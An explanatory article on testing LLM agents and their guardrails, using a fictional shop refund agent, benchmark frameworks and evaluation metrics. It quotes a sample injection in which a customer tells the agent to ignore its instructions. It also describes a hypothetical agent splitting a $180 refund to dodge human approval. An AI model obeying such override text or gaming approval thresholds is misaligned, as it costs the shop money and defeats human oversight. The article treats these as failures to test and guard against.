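# Evaluating LLM agents: component quality, whole-system behaviour and guardrails

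## Agents, guardrails and why testing the parts is not enough

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as an order database or a payment service, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. Because an agent can change records and move money, developers usually surround it with guardrails, which are checks or restrictions outside the agent's judgement that can block, change or escalate an input, an action or an output.

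*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining a whole car under various driving conditions. Testing the parts is still useful, but an agent can give a customer the wrong refund even when every part works as intended.

### One run, step by step

Ordinary software around the model, the scaffold (some developers call it a harness), passes it prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. The scaffold runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no further tool call.

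The example from here on is a fictional refund agent for an online shop, and all its numbers are illustrative. It has five tools: `verify_identity`, `find_order`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`. The shop has two firm requirements. The agent must verify the customer's identity, find the order and read the refund policy, in any sequence, before it issues a refund. An employee must approve any refund above $100.

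Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked.

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of the five tools and the customer's message.
2. The model requests a call to `verify_identity`. Nothing has happened outside the model yet; it has only written a request.
3. The scaffold runs the call, and the tool returns "verified".
4. The scaffold adds the request and the result to the prompt, which is the agent's working memory.
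5. The model reads the longer prompt and requests `find_order`, which returns a $60 kettle, delivered six days ago. On the next pass it requests `read_policy` and learns that the shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery.
6. The model requests `issue_refund` for $60, and the payment service pays.
7. The model requests `send_message` to tell the customer, then writes a closing line, and the loop ends.

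Step 4 simplifies how memory works. A long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Bolin explains that Codex handles this by replacing the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it. A refund agent handling a long complaint may therefore end up relying on a summary of what it decided earlier when it makes its final decisions.

A run is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the end. The path is the ordered sequence of tool calls in that run, and the trace is the full log, including prompts, results and guardrail decisions. The final state is whatever the run leaves behind in the shop's systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial, the trace a transcript and the final state an outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent can say that it has booked your flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation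 exists in the database.

### Where the guardrails sit

A guardrail can act at several points in a run. Some guardrails are fixed code, which always gives the same result for the same input. Others are models, usually classifiers that label text as acceptable or not.

| Place | In the refund agent | Fixed code or model |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Screens the customer's message before the model reads it | Either, often both |
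| Check before a tool call | Stops `issue_refund` unless all three checks have succeeded in this run | Fixed code |
| Access permissions | Let the agent look up orders but not edit them | Fixed code |
| Human approval | Holds any refund above $100 | Fixed code pauses the run, a person decides |
| Output filter | Screens the reply for false promises or another customer's data | Usually a model, sometimes with fixed patterns |

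Input filters tend to combine model-based classifiers with fixed code. In an example from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Classifiers check the message alongside plain code, such as length limits and lists of banned terms. Airbnb's support agent has a similar arrangement, according to the abstract of Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng's QCon San Francisco talk, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Fixed code first removes encoding tricks, and then classifiers check both the user's messages and the agent's drafts.

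*Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a single language model to filter both input and output, with the output filter as the last barrier before the user. This filter can catch a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the agent, but it cannot prevent the refund, because `issue_refund` has already run by the time the agent drafts its message.

Text filters have a second weakness, which *AgentTrust* (2026) illustrates with Llama Guard, a widely used family of open classifiers. If a command would erase a whole disk, such a classifier's verdict depends on the surrounding text, not on the command being irreversible. A refund agent needs a guardrail that checks the action itself.

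A check before the tool call can block forbidden actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides the process into three phases: the model proposes an action, a checker that is not a language model allows or denies it, and trusted code carries it out if it is allowed. If the checker is correct and every action has to pass through it, the model may still propose a forbidden action, but no text it produces can cause that action to be carried out.

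*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind, built in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs, and tested on simulated retail, airline and telecom customer service. Of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped, 411 came too early in the run, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. Of those 411, 164 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. So real models, at least the fairly small ones in this experiment, do pay before checking. The proof behind the guard holds only if the guard receives an accurate view of the shop's records, every consequential call goes through it, and the written policy is the right one.

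Access permissions are also fixed code, but they often use less information. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, enforces them at a gateway outside the agent's code, so they apply however a developer builds the agent. One sample rule in AWS documentation lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds below $500. The rule checks the user and the amount but not what happened earlier in the run, so it would allow a $60 refund to a customer whose identity nobody had verified. Enforcing the refund agent's three-checks requirement takes a guardrail with access to the run's history.

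OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a run pauses for human approval. The run records an approval request instead of calling the tool, a person or a policy approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes where it stopped. It also warns that when several agents are chained together, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer, so a refund tool in the middle of the chain needs its own check.

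Once a guardrail can stop an action, a tester has to count attempted and executed violations separately. When the model requests `issue_refund` before `verify_identity`, the violation is attempted if the guardrail denies the call and executed if the money goes out. A guardrail can also stop a refund that the policy permits, which is a false block.

### Four ways to evaluate

Component evaluation runs only part of the agent, while whole-system evaluation runs all of it. After a run, the tester can examine the final state or the path the agent took to reach it.

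A component is any part that testers can examine separately, such as the model, a tool, the memory or a guardrail. A developer can test `verify_identity` by feeding it genuine and forged details and counting the errors. For the model's use of tools, Mohammadi and colleagues suggest measuring separately whether it calls a tool when it needs one, whether it picks the right one and whether it fills in the right values.

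After a run of the kettle case, the final state should show one $60 refund to the right customer, and the path should show three checks before the payment. If the agent skips `verify_identity` and the customer happens to be honest, the shop's records will be correct, but the run was still a bad one. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 262 papers on validating agents, calls this "outcome-preserving but procedurally defective behavior".

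Testers can also be too strict about the steps an agent takes. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls break too easily, because agents regularly find valid approaches the test's designer did not anticipate. They say it is often better to grade the result. Yet Anthropic's own sample test for a refund task requires an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation. I think these are compatible, because a test can require a few calls and leave the other steps to the agent.

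Whole-system evaluation runs the model, scaffold, tools, memory and guardrails together. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that the score mainly reflects the model when the scaffold is fixed, whereas a comparison of scaffolds measures the whole design. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project made 21,730 runs with nine models and nine scaffolds to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) adds prompt formats and the model's settings to the unstated factors that affect a score. A shop that rewrites its agent's instructions therefore has a new system to test, even if the model is the same.

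### Five assumptions that agents strain

Engineers also test ordinary software in stages, starting with each function, then the connections between functions, then the complete program. They treat the accumulated results as grounds for trust. Mirto and colleagues identify five assumptions behind this practice that hold less well for agents: determinacy, decomposition, specification, environment and time. The refund-agent failures below are illustrative.

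Determinacy means the same test gives the same result, or a predictably equivalent one, but a language model's output varies from run to run. The refund agent might handle the cracked kettle correctly nine times, then on the tenth skip `read_policy` and pay the refund based only on the customer's claim. A developer who ran the test once would probably see it pass. According to Mirto and colleagues, the tester needs to establish how much variation is acceptable.

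Decomposition uses evidence about components, plus some tests of how they connect, to support a claim about the system. Suppose a customer proves her identity and then, by mistake or otherwise, gives a stranger's order number. `verify_identity` confirms who she is, `find_order` returns the order with that number, and `issue_refund` pays the amount it receives. Each tool works correctly, but the shop refunds her for a purchase she never made because nothing in the run compares the name on the order with the customer's name.

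Another assumption is that developers can specify what they want as explicit properties. "Escalate appropriately" is hard to state that way, and even a precise rule can have loopholes. The shop requires an employee to approve refunds above $100. If a customer returns a $180 coffee machine and the agent issues two refunds of $90, each refund follows the rule and no employee sees the case. Using a loophole is not always harmful, which makes specification harder. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a gap in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and reached a better solution for the user than the planned one, but the test marked it as a failure.

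Testers of ordinary software can often control the environment by replacing outside services with stable stand-ins. The refund agent's test payment service might always answer at once, while the real one sometimes pays and then times out before it confirms. The agent then gets an error and tries again, and the customer receives $120 for a $60 kettle. Sankar and colleagues designed their guard for this case. It records a permitted call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a one-time action while its result is unknown.

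The last of the five is time. An agent that was correct at release can become wrong later, although conventional practice treats correctness as something developers establish before release. Suppose that three months after launch the warehouse updates its software, and the date that `find_order` returns changes from the day of delivery to the day of dispatch. The agent still counts 30 days from that date, so it starts to turn away customers who have a few days left, even though its pre-release tests are still recorded as passes.

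Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that some of these problems are older than agents. Engineers who test distributed software have dealt with unpredictable timing for decades, and those who test vehicles and medical devices know about changeable environments. Agents add, or make much worse, the problems of an open-ended choice of actions, tools whose meaning depends on natural language, and a memory that changes behaviour over time. The five assumptions are the researchers' own synthesis, and they acknowledge that evidence about the whole paths deployed agents take is still scarce. They still see a use for older methods, namely component tests where inputs and outputs are stable, tests of the agreed format between programs, and deliberate faults in tool responses. But these methods provide no way to infer from working parts that the whole run will be acceptable.

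One practical question is how to combine evidence about the parts with evidence about the whole. The refund agent's `verify_identity` might pass 10,000 tests, while in 300 runs of the whole system the agent twice requests a refund too early and the guardrail blocks both requests. These results do not add up to a single score, so someone has to weigh them when deciding whether to release the agent.

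Developers can organise the tests in two ways. One is to list every path they accept and compare each run with the list. Even the cracked kettle case has six acceptable paths, because the refund agent can make its three checks in any order, and allowing for a retry or a question to the customer adds more. The other is to start with a few principles, which are short general statements such as "stays within its assigned task", and a few behavioural dimensions, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as consistency across repeated runs. Developers then check each run against rules that a program can apply. For qualities that a program cannot check, they use a rubric, which is a set of written scoring criteria for a person or another language model acting as judge.

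## Choosing principles and behavioural dimensions to test

"Stays within its assigned task" is a reasonable requirement for an agent, but nobody can test it as it stands. A tester first has to decide what the task is, what could go wrong outside it and what would count as a failure. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) set out part of a method for doing this. They wrote it for MLCommons, an industry association that produces benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method). For each principle, they look for hazards (bad things that might happen) and failure modes (ways those things might come about). The tester then has to choose the test conditions, the evidence to collect and the pass mark.

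### From a principle to a pass mark

McGregor and colleagues suggest testing this principle with a set of requests that fall outside the agent's task description. In their example, a customer asks an airline's booking agent for concert tickets. The agent passes if it explains that it can only help with flights, and fails if it tries to process the request in the flight-booking system.

The refund agent is more likely to go wrong by using a permitted tool for the wrong purpose than by attempting something its tools can't do, such as buying concert tickets. Suppose a customer's kettle arrives undamaged, but she asks for $40 because she missed half a day's work waiting for the courier. The agent verifies her identity, finds the order, reads the policy and pays. The shop's guardrails allow the payment because all three checks have succeeded and the amount is below $100. But the payment is compensation,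 and the shop only gave the agent the job of refunding goods.

The table below turns the principle into a test that would catch this. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Step | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Principle | The agent stays within its assigned task, which is to pay the refunds that the shop's policy covers and answer questions about them |
| Hazard | The shop pays money it does not owe, or a customer relies on a promise the shop will not keep |
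| Way of failing | A customer describes some other claim as a refund, adds it to a genuine refund, or keeps asking after a refusal |
| Test condition | 200 different requests outside the task and 100 ordinary refund requests, on a copy of the shop's systems with the guardrails on |
| Evidence | Payments in the final state, `issue_refund` calls in the trace, and the wording of the reply |
| Pass mark | No improper payments and at most four attempted ones in the 200 runs; the right refund for at least 97 of the 100 ordinary customers |

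The tester writes each case so that only one total payment is right. The customer who missed work should get $0. If her kettle had also arrived cracked, she should get $60. A program can then check the payments without interpreting the conversation. Grading the reply still requires a rubric, because the agent could pay nothing but promise her a $40 voucher.

The ordinary requests are there because an agent that refused everybody would otherwise get a perfect score.

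An agent that pays improperly on 1.5% of such requests still has about a 5% chance of making no improper payments in 200 runs (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05), so a clean test of that length doesn't show that the agent never makes them. If the shop receives 10,000 such requests a year, a 1.5% rate would mean 150 improper payments, or $6,000 at $40 each. A shop that can't accept that loss needs a longer test. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs. These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the test requests resemble real customers' requests, which is hard to guarantee before release.

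McGregor and colleagues set four conditions for including a principle. It must not prescribe how developers build the agent, and breaking it must put someone at risk of harm. A tester must be able to confirm that the agent follows it, through direct evidence or a clear declaration by the deployer. Finally, following it more closely must always be better. "Stays within its assigned task" meets this last condition only if the tester also counts customers the agent wrongly refuses.

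### The MLCommons maturity ladder

MLCommons (2025) began the project with a question close to the refund example. It asked people which evaluations they would need if they were approving the launch of an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. The early plan had four categories: correctness, safety, security and control. By December 2025 the working group had replaced them with a series of levels that an agent moves up separately for each task.

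| Level | Question | Principles it adds |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Do research benchmarks suggest that an agent may be able to do the task? | None |
| R1 Capable | Can the agent do the task? | Is correct in usual circumstances |
| R2 Bounded | Does it stay within its supported tasks? | Keeps to its boundaries |
| R3a Confidential | Does it protect confidential information? | Protects confidential data |
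| R3b Controlled | Does it act at the user's direction? | Includes the user; gets explicit consent |
| R3c Robust | Does it cope with unusual circumstances? | Is correct in unusual circumstances; handles exceptions; handles uncertainty |
| R4 Secure | Does it resist attack? | Defends against attacks; prevents harmful use |
| R5 Reliable | Is it consistent and helpful? | Explains its actions; serves the declared interests; ignores irrelevant features; is predictable; takes no needless risk |

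The three R3 levels can run in parallel. R5 is a catch-all that the working group may later split up.

McGregor and colleagues chose principles over a list of risks because a buyer's situation rarely matches the benchmark exactly. A list of what can go wrong in airline booking is of little use to a shop that sells kettles. Evidence that an agent keeps to its boundaries is more useful to the shop, although an agent that refuses to book concert tickets in the airline test may still wrongly pay compensation for a late kettle. The group accepts this limit and expects buyers to use the ladder to pick a few candidates, then test those themselves.

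The group plans to build a benchmark for a given level only after some agent has reached the level below, mainly because companies could use agents for thousands of tasks and a good benchmark for each would take immense effort. The order also reflects what buyers need to know. Few people care whether an agent is bounded if it cannot do the job, and a claim about confidentiality means little until someone has defined the range of tasks it covers. Security comes late because agents without boundaries or robustness seldom resist attackers, and because many security tests check whether an attacker can make the agent break an earlier requirement.

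MLCommons illustrates this on its website with fictional agents that order stock for small shops. BodegaBot scores 98% on the research benchmark, 90% for capability and 95% for boundaries, but only 23% for robustness, so it is "not eligible" for a security test. InventoryAI scores 95% on the research benchmark but 54% for capability, because its developers had tuned it to the research benchmark. R1 is partly designed to detect such tuning.

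This order makes sense for an association that has to ration its effort, but a shop should test its agent for every serious hazard before release, whichever level the hazard belongs to. "Not eligible" means that nobody has tested the agent's security, and people will start trying to trick the refund agent on its first day.

#### No task had clearly passed R0

McGregor and colleagues looked at research benchmarks for four tasks. For airline booking, retail orders and mobile-phone support, they used benchmarks from the τ-bench family, which includes τ²-bench, and reported how often agents passed four runs in a row. This measure is demanding because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes four independent runs only 66% of the time. They did not find performance good enough to justify building an R1 benchmark in any of the three tasks. For running a vending-machine business, they measured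 profit against a $10,000 target and concluded that the results "may" justify an R1 benchmark after a closer look, but none of the four tasks had moved up to R1.

They also argue that research benchmarks can safely show what agents cannot do. By their reasoning, if no agent can solve the airline benchmark, no agent can book flights reliably, but an agent that solves it may have exploited some quirk of the test. I would not rely on failure as evidence of inability, because a benchmark can also understate what an agent can do. In the τ²-bench airline case in the previous section, Opus 4.5 failed because it found a better solution than the planned one. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks frequently find brittle or incomplete checking programs. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* now lists a "clean" version of the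 airline benchmark beside the original. A faulty test could therefore keep a task at R0 after agents have learned to do it.

These verdicts are a year old. The ladder still appears to be at v0.1. MLCommons (2025) first called it "a collection of benchmarks", but a later text describes it as a "progressive evaluation framework", which is more accurate while the upper levels have no benchmarks. The tests beneath it have become outdated faster. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both the τ²-bench phone-support test and a newer banking test from the same family under "Legacy Evaluations", so the R0 verdict on phone support is probably out of date. But consistency is still a problem. Princeton University reports that every model it evaluated showed a substantial gap between solving a task at least once in several attempts and solving it every time. Whether airline booking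 or retail would now earn an R1 benchmark depends on the second, stricter measure.

### Five dimensions and eight dimensions

Mirto and colleagues designed their taxonomy to sort research on validating agents, so its five dimensions are not successive levels. Each dimension is a different way someone's grounds for trusting an agent can fail. The team assigned each of its 262 papers to one main dimension and separately recorded the kinds of evidence the paper contributed.

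| Dimension | How trust fails | Papers | Most common evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The agent treats similar cases differently or takes steps it cannot justify | 105 (40%) | Benchmarks (97 papers) |
| Safety | It takes a harmful action or fails in an uncontrolled way | 61 (23%) | Benchmarks (38), monitoring during runs (32) |
| Multi-agent | Decisions that are acceptable separately conflict when combined | 47 (18%) | Benchmarks (36) |
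| Regulatory | An outsider cannot reconstruct or check what happened | 35 (13%) | Assurance cases (20) |
| Temporal | Old evidence no longer applies after something changes | 14 (5%) | Assurance cases (8) |

Their behavioural example happens to be a support agent that follows different refund procedures for equivalent complaints.

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim, such as "this agent is safe to release", to the evidence for it. None of the 105 behavioural papers contributed one. Researchers have produced many scores for agents' behaviour but very little on how to argue from those scores to a decision, which teams preparing a release need.

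The counts show how much researchers have published, and Mirto and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of quality. A single reviewer selected the papers, and one of the search queries used the taxonomy's own vocabulary. Some shares also depend heavily on which papers are included. Without the 110 papers that came only from IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, the regulatory share drops from 13% to 4%. Temporal work, however, remains the smallest category, or ties for smallest, in every alternative count of the whole collection that Mirto and colleagues report. A shop worried about the change in `find_order`'s delivery dates will therefore find few papers to help.

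Mirto and colleagues also do not claim that five is the right number of dimensions. A second reviewer labelled all 262 papers independently and chose the same main dimension for 226 of them. Mirto and colleagues say this shows that people can apply the labels consistently. Showing that the five dimensions are complete or independent of one another would still take an expert panel or a formal analysis.

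In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose eight dimensions for evaluating language models, agents and systems that handle images or sound: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. They call the set a "common spine" because the same eight apply to every system, and evaluators mark a dimension "not applicable" if they have no suitable measure for it. Each measure keeps its own scale, and a fixed rule converts the result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). Evaluators report the eight bands separately so that high capability cannot hide poor safety. Anyone who wants a weighted total must declare the weights before scoring.

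Some results override the normal bands. If 20% or more of an agent's actions are unsafe, it scores 0 for safety and is flagged as unsuitable for deployment. If it asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, it scores at most 1 for oversight.

The default thresholds look far too lenient for the refund agent. It makes five tool calls in a typical run, and only one of them pays money. If it paid the wrong refund in every run, 20% of its actions would be unsafe, and the override would only just apply. If it paid the wrong refund in one run out of five, the rate would be 4%, and the framework gives its top score to rates below 5% by default. The default for refusals is also odd. The top band is for systems that refuse between 85% and 95% of unsafe requests, so, as written, a system that refused all of them would miss it. Raza and colleagues describe the thresholds as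 defaults and say they still need to be calibrated for each use, and that the framework has yet to be validated in practice. A shop that borrows the eight dimensions should set its own thresholds and count improper payments per run.

### Why the sets differ

McGregor and colleagues write mainly for people deciding whether to deploy a finished product for one task, so their unit of evaluation is the product on that task, and the order of the levels matters. Mirto and colleagues ask what evidence would justify trusting an agent throughout its working life, so they give changes over time a separate dimension. The framework from Raza and colleagues is for developers and overseers who need to compare very different systems, and it includes governance and energy use, which aren't visible to a customer asking for a refund.

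Evaluations with narrower purposes use different sets of dimensions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, wanted to compare scaffolds, so they grouped their measures by stage of the run: reasoning, action, answer and runtime quality. With the same model in nine scaffolds, average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77, while planning, tool use and efficiency varied much more. A developer choosing a scaffold needs to see those differences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers only reliability, which it divides into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

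A shop can therefore borrow from several sets. It should start from the decision it has to make and add a dimension only if a bad result on it would change that decision.

### Checking a set before using it

The most useful check is to take past failures and see where each would show up. A shop can use its own complaints and reversed refunds, along with public incidents. McGregor and colleagues do some of this. Under defence against attacks, for example, they cite a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The next table applies the check to failures of the refund agent, and the placements are a matter of judgement.

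| Failure | MLCommons ladder | Mirto and colleagues | Raza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips `read_policy` in one run out of ten | R5, predictability | Behavioural | Robustness |
| Pays $40 in compensation | R2, boundaries | Behavioural or safety | Safety |
| Pays twice after a timeout | R3c, exceptions | Behavioural or safety | Robustness |
| Splits a $180 refund to avoid approval | R5, declared interests | Safety | Oversight |
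| Misreads delivery dates after an update | R3c, but only if the test includes the change | Temporal | Robustness or governance |

All five failures fit in all three sets, but some fit awkwardly. The split refund, which defeats the shop's only human check, belongs to the last level of the ladder. The misread dates fit clearly only in the taxonomy from Mirto and colleagues. With either of the other two sets, the shop would need to add its own requirement to repeat the tests after any tool change.

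The table also shows where dimensions overlap. Two of the failures could count as either behavioural or safety failures. The reviewers working for Mirto and colleagues disagreed about the same boundary in 12 of their 36 disagreements, even though they had a written rule for it. Some overlap is harmless when the shop reads each result separately, but in a weighted total, a single double payment could lower two scores and count twice. The simplest remedy is to score each kind of failure under only one dimension. Raza and colleagues do this for disturbances, putting ordinary ones under robustness and deliberate attacks under safety.

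A principle also has to be measurable. McGregor and colleagues list 15 principles above R0 but report no existing benchmark for ten of them, including consent, confidentiality and the handling of exceptions. The shop can still test these, but it will have to write most of the tests itself. For the timeout case, it can make its test payment service process the payment and then return an error. It should first try each test on an agent that is certain to fail, such as one that refuses every request, because the test is faulty if that agent passes.

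The last check is whether different people reach the same verdict. Two employees can grade the same traces without consulting each other. The share of verdicts on which they agree can mislead, though, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two reviewers working for Mirto and colleagues agreed on 86% of papers. Given how often each used each label, chance alone would have produced about 27%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.81. Suppose two shop employees grade 100 replies. Each marks five as failing, but they have only one of those in common. They agree on 92% of replies, more than the reviewers did, but chance alone would produce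 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. The employees should discuss the eight replies they disagreed about, rewrite the rubric and grade a fresh sample. Steunebrink likewise recommends piloting with human judges when designing a rubric.

### Are principles too vague to test?

A critic could say that all this tests the tester's choices, not the principle. For example, one shop might treat compensation for a missed morning as part of the refund agent's task, and another might not. The same payment would then pass one shop's test and fail the other's, though both would claim to have tested whether the agent "stays within its assigned task".

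Some of the ladder's other principles are even more open to dispute. McGregor and colleagues say that an airline's booking agent serves its declared interests if it sells a premium ticket to a customer who would also have accepted basic economy. Many customers would call that a failure, and better measurement would not settle the disagreement, which is about whom the agent should serve. Another principle requires that the agent never pass over an action with a better expected outcome and no extra risk. To check that, a tester would need to know the expected outcome of every action the agent did not take.

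Testers grade the agent against the written test, which includes a task description, evidence and a pass mark, rather than against the general principle. If two shops define the task differently, anyone can compare their tests and see why the results differ. The general principle is useful earlier, when the tester is looking for cases. An agent can follow the shop's three-checks rule and still pay $40 for a missed morning. A tester who starts from that rule may never try a request for that payment, but the principle "stays within its assigned task" gives them a reason to try it.

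I think this reply works for the boundary principle, because the shop can describe the task and count the payments. It does not work for the principle about actions the agent never took, which a shop should drop or replace with something it can observe. The reply also works only if the shop writes the test before seeing the results. Otherwise a tester can stretch the task description to cover whatever the agent did.

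## Testing the model, tools and memory separately

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $60 when the shop owed her $40. The payment record shows the mistake but not its cause. The model may have misread the policy, `find_order` may have returned the wrong price, or the memory may have lost the record of an earlier refund. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, describes the same problem with coding agents, where a full run can take hours and still give little idea of which part to fix. Testing each component separately is quicker and narrows down the cause.

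*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends evaluating the system as a whole. It argues that isolating the model will become increasingly impractical because developers often don't disclose how new systems work inside. This is good advice for teams that buy a finished agent, but teams that build their own can usually call the model, each tool and the memory separately.

### Component tests, from instructions to memory

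To test instruction following, the tester gives the model the agent's instructions and a prepared conversation, then checks its next step. The most useful cases give the model a reason to skip an instruction. For example, a customer says she has already read the refund policy, so the agent doesn't need to check it. The model should still request `read_policy`. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) measures instruction following by checking the log for a policy look-up before the agent acts. A program can count look-ups easily, but an agent can read a policy and then ignore it, so the tester should also check what the agent does next.

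The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, has separate tasks for choosing a tool and for filling in its arguments (the values passed to it, such as an order number). According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the "Simple" tasks give the model one tool, so they mainly test arguments, while the "Multiple" tasks give it several tools and it must pick one. *Notation Matters* (2026) explains that the benchmark also includes requests that no available tool can handle and requests with missing information. The refund agent needs to be tested on both kinds of request. If a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number, the agent should ask for the number rather than guess it.

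A program can grade these calls by comparing them with a reference answer. *UniToolCall* (2026) checks for an exact match first and, if there isn't one, uses text similarity. Similarity is reasonable for a free-text argument such as the reason for a refund, but an amount or an order number has to match exactly.

Evaluators should score tool choice and arguments separately. Suppose the model picks the right tool in 96 of 100 cases and fills in the right values in 84 of those 96. Its argument accuracy is 87.5%, and 84% of its calls are fully correct. A developer who saw only the 84% would not know that 12 of the 16 errors were in the arguments.

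The next test is whether the model can make sense of an error. Akshathala and colleagues recommend testing the wording of error messages too, because "Operation Failed" gives the model nothing to act on, while a message about missing permissions can stop it from trying the same thing again. The evidence on wording is mixed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites work on agents that query graph databases, in which detecting the failure and retrying mattered, but raw database errors worked about as well as more detailed feedback. Retrying a payment is riskier, so after a timeout the refund agent should check whether the money has gone out before it tries again.

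The scaffold also affects the model's input. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance, whereas OpenAI's agent software turns the failure into a message that developers can customise. The test should therefore use the same error handling as the live agent.

Models are much worse at noticing errors when there is no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers inserted faults into the tools of agents built on six models. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. Even the second figure overstates their ability to detect faults, because they reported problems that did not exist at a rate of 26.8%. A prompt asking for a check after every call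 did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of fault. The refund agent's tests should therefore include a `find_order` response that gives the price of a $60 kettle as $600.

Memory needs separate tests for storage and retrieval, since an agent can't retrieve a fact that it never stored. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several memory systems on long simulated conversations containing about 15,000 labelled facts. It checked which facts each system stored, which it updated when something changed, and how well it then answered questions. On the shorter version of the test, one system, Mem0, stored 42.9% of the facts it should have, made 25.5% of the required updates correctly and answered 53.0% of the questions correctly. Many updates failed because the original fact was missing, which the question score alone would not have revealed. Newer systems store far more.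 *MemReader* (2026) reports 96.6% on the same storage measure.

#### Precision, recall and F1

An agent can retrieve irrelevant facts or miss relevant ones. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes between conversations, and a customer who received $20 for a broken kettle lid now wants a refund for the whole kettle. Five stored facts are relevant: the order number, the delivery date, the damage, a photo and the earlier $20 refund. The agent retrieves the order number, the delivery date, the damage and the customer's newsletter preference. Three of these four facts are relevant.

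Precision = relevant facts retrieved / all facts retrieved = 3/4 = 75%

Recall = relevant facts retrieved / all relevant facts = 3/5 = 60%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

F1 combines precision and recall, and stays close to the lower one when they differ a lot. An agent that retrieved only the order number would have 100% precision and 20% recall. The ordinary average would be 60%, but F1 would be 33%.

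None of these measures depends on which fact is missing. The photo and the earlier refund count equally, although only the missing refund makes the agent pay $60 instead of $40. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a version of recall that weights each fact by its importance.

### Traces, mocks and assertions

Many failures are too rare or too awkward to wait for. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and AWS produce them on demand. Structural testing examines what happens inside the agent as well as its answer. It uses recorded traces, mocks (stand-ins that return prepared replies) and assertions (conditions that must be true for the test to pass).

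A structural test of the refund agent's three-checks rule could work like this:

1. The tester replaces the model with a mock that requests `issue_refund` for $60 straight away.
2. The real scaffold and the real guardrail handle the request, with a test payment service behind them.
3. The scaffold records the trace.
4. Assertions check that the trace contains the request, that the guardrail denied it and that the payment service paid nothing.

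A real model might make this mistake once in several hundred runs, but the mock makes it every time. The test has no model fees and takes a fraction of a second, so the shop can run it after every change to its code.

Testers can also mock only part of a conversation. In one test that Kohl and colleagues describe, prepared replies take a driver-assistance agent through a greeting and a check of the car. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and assertions check that it looked up the available appointments and booked one. These assertions work in any language because they examine tool calls, not wording. Kohl and colleagues run many cheap tests of single parts, fewer tests of how parts interact and fewest of the whole agent, and each level starts only if the previous one passes. They report faster diagnosis of faults but acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative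 and that they did not compare their results with those of teams working without such tests.

#### What mocking cannot reveal

The mocked refund test shows that the guardrail stops an early payment, but not how often the real model would request one. Similarly, a test with the old mock of `find_order` would still pass after the warehouse update changed the dates that `find_order` returns. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test of how parts work together reveals little if every part is a mock.

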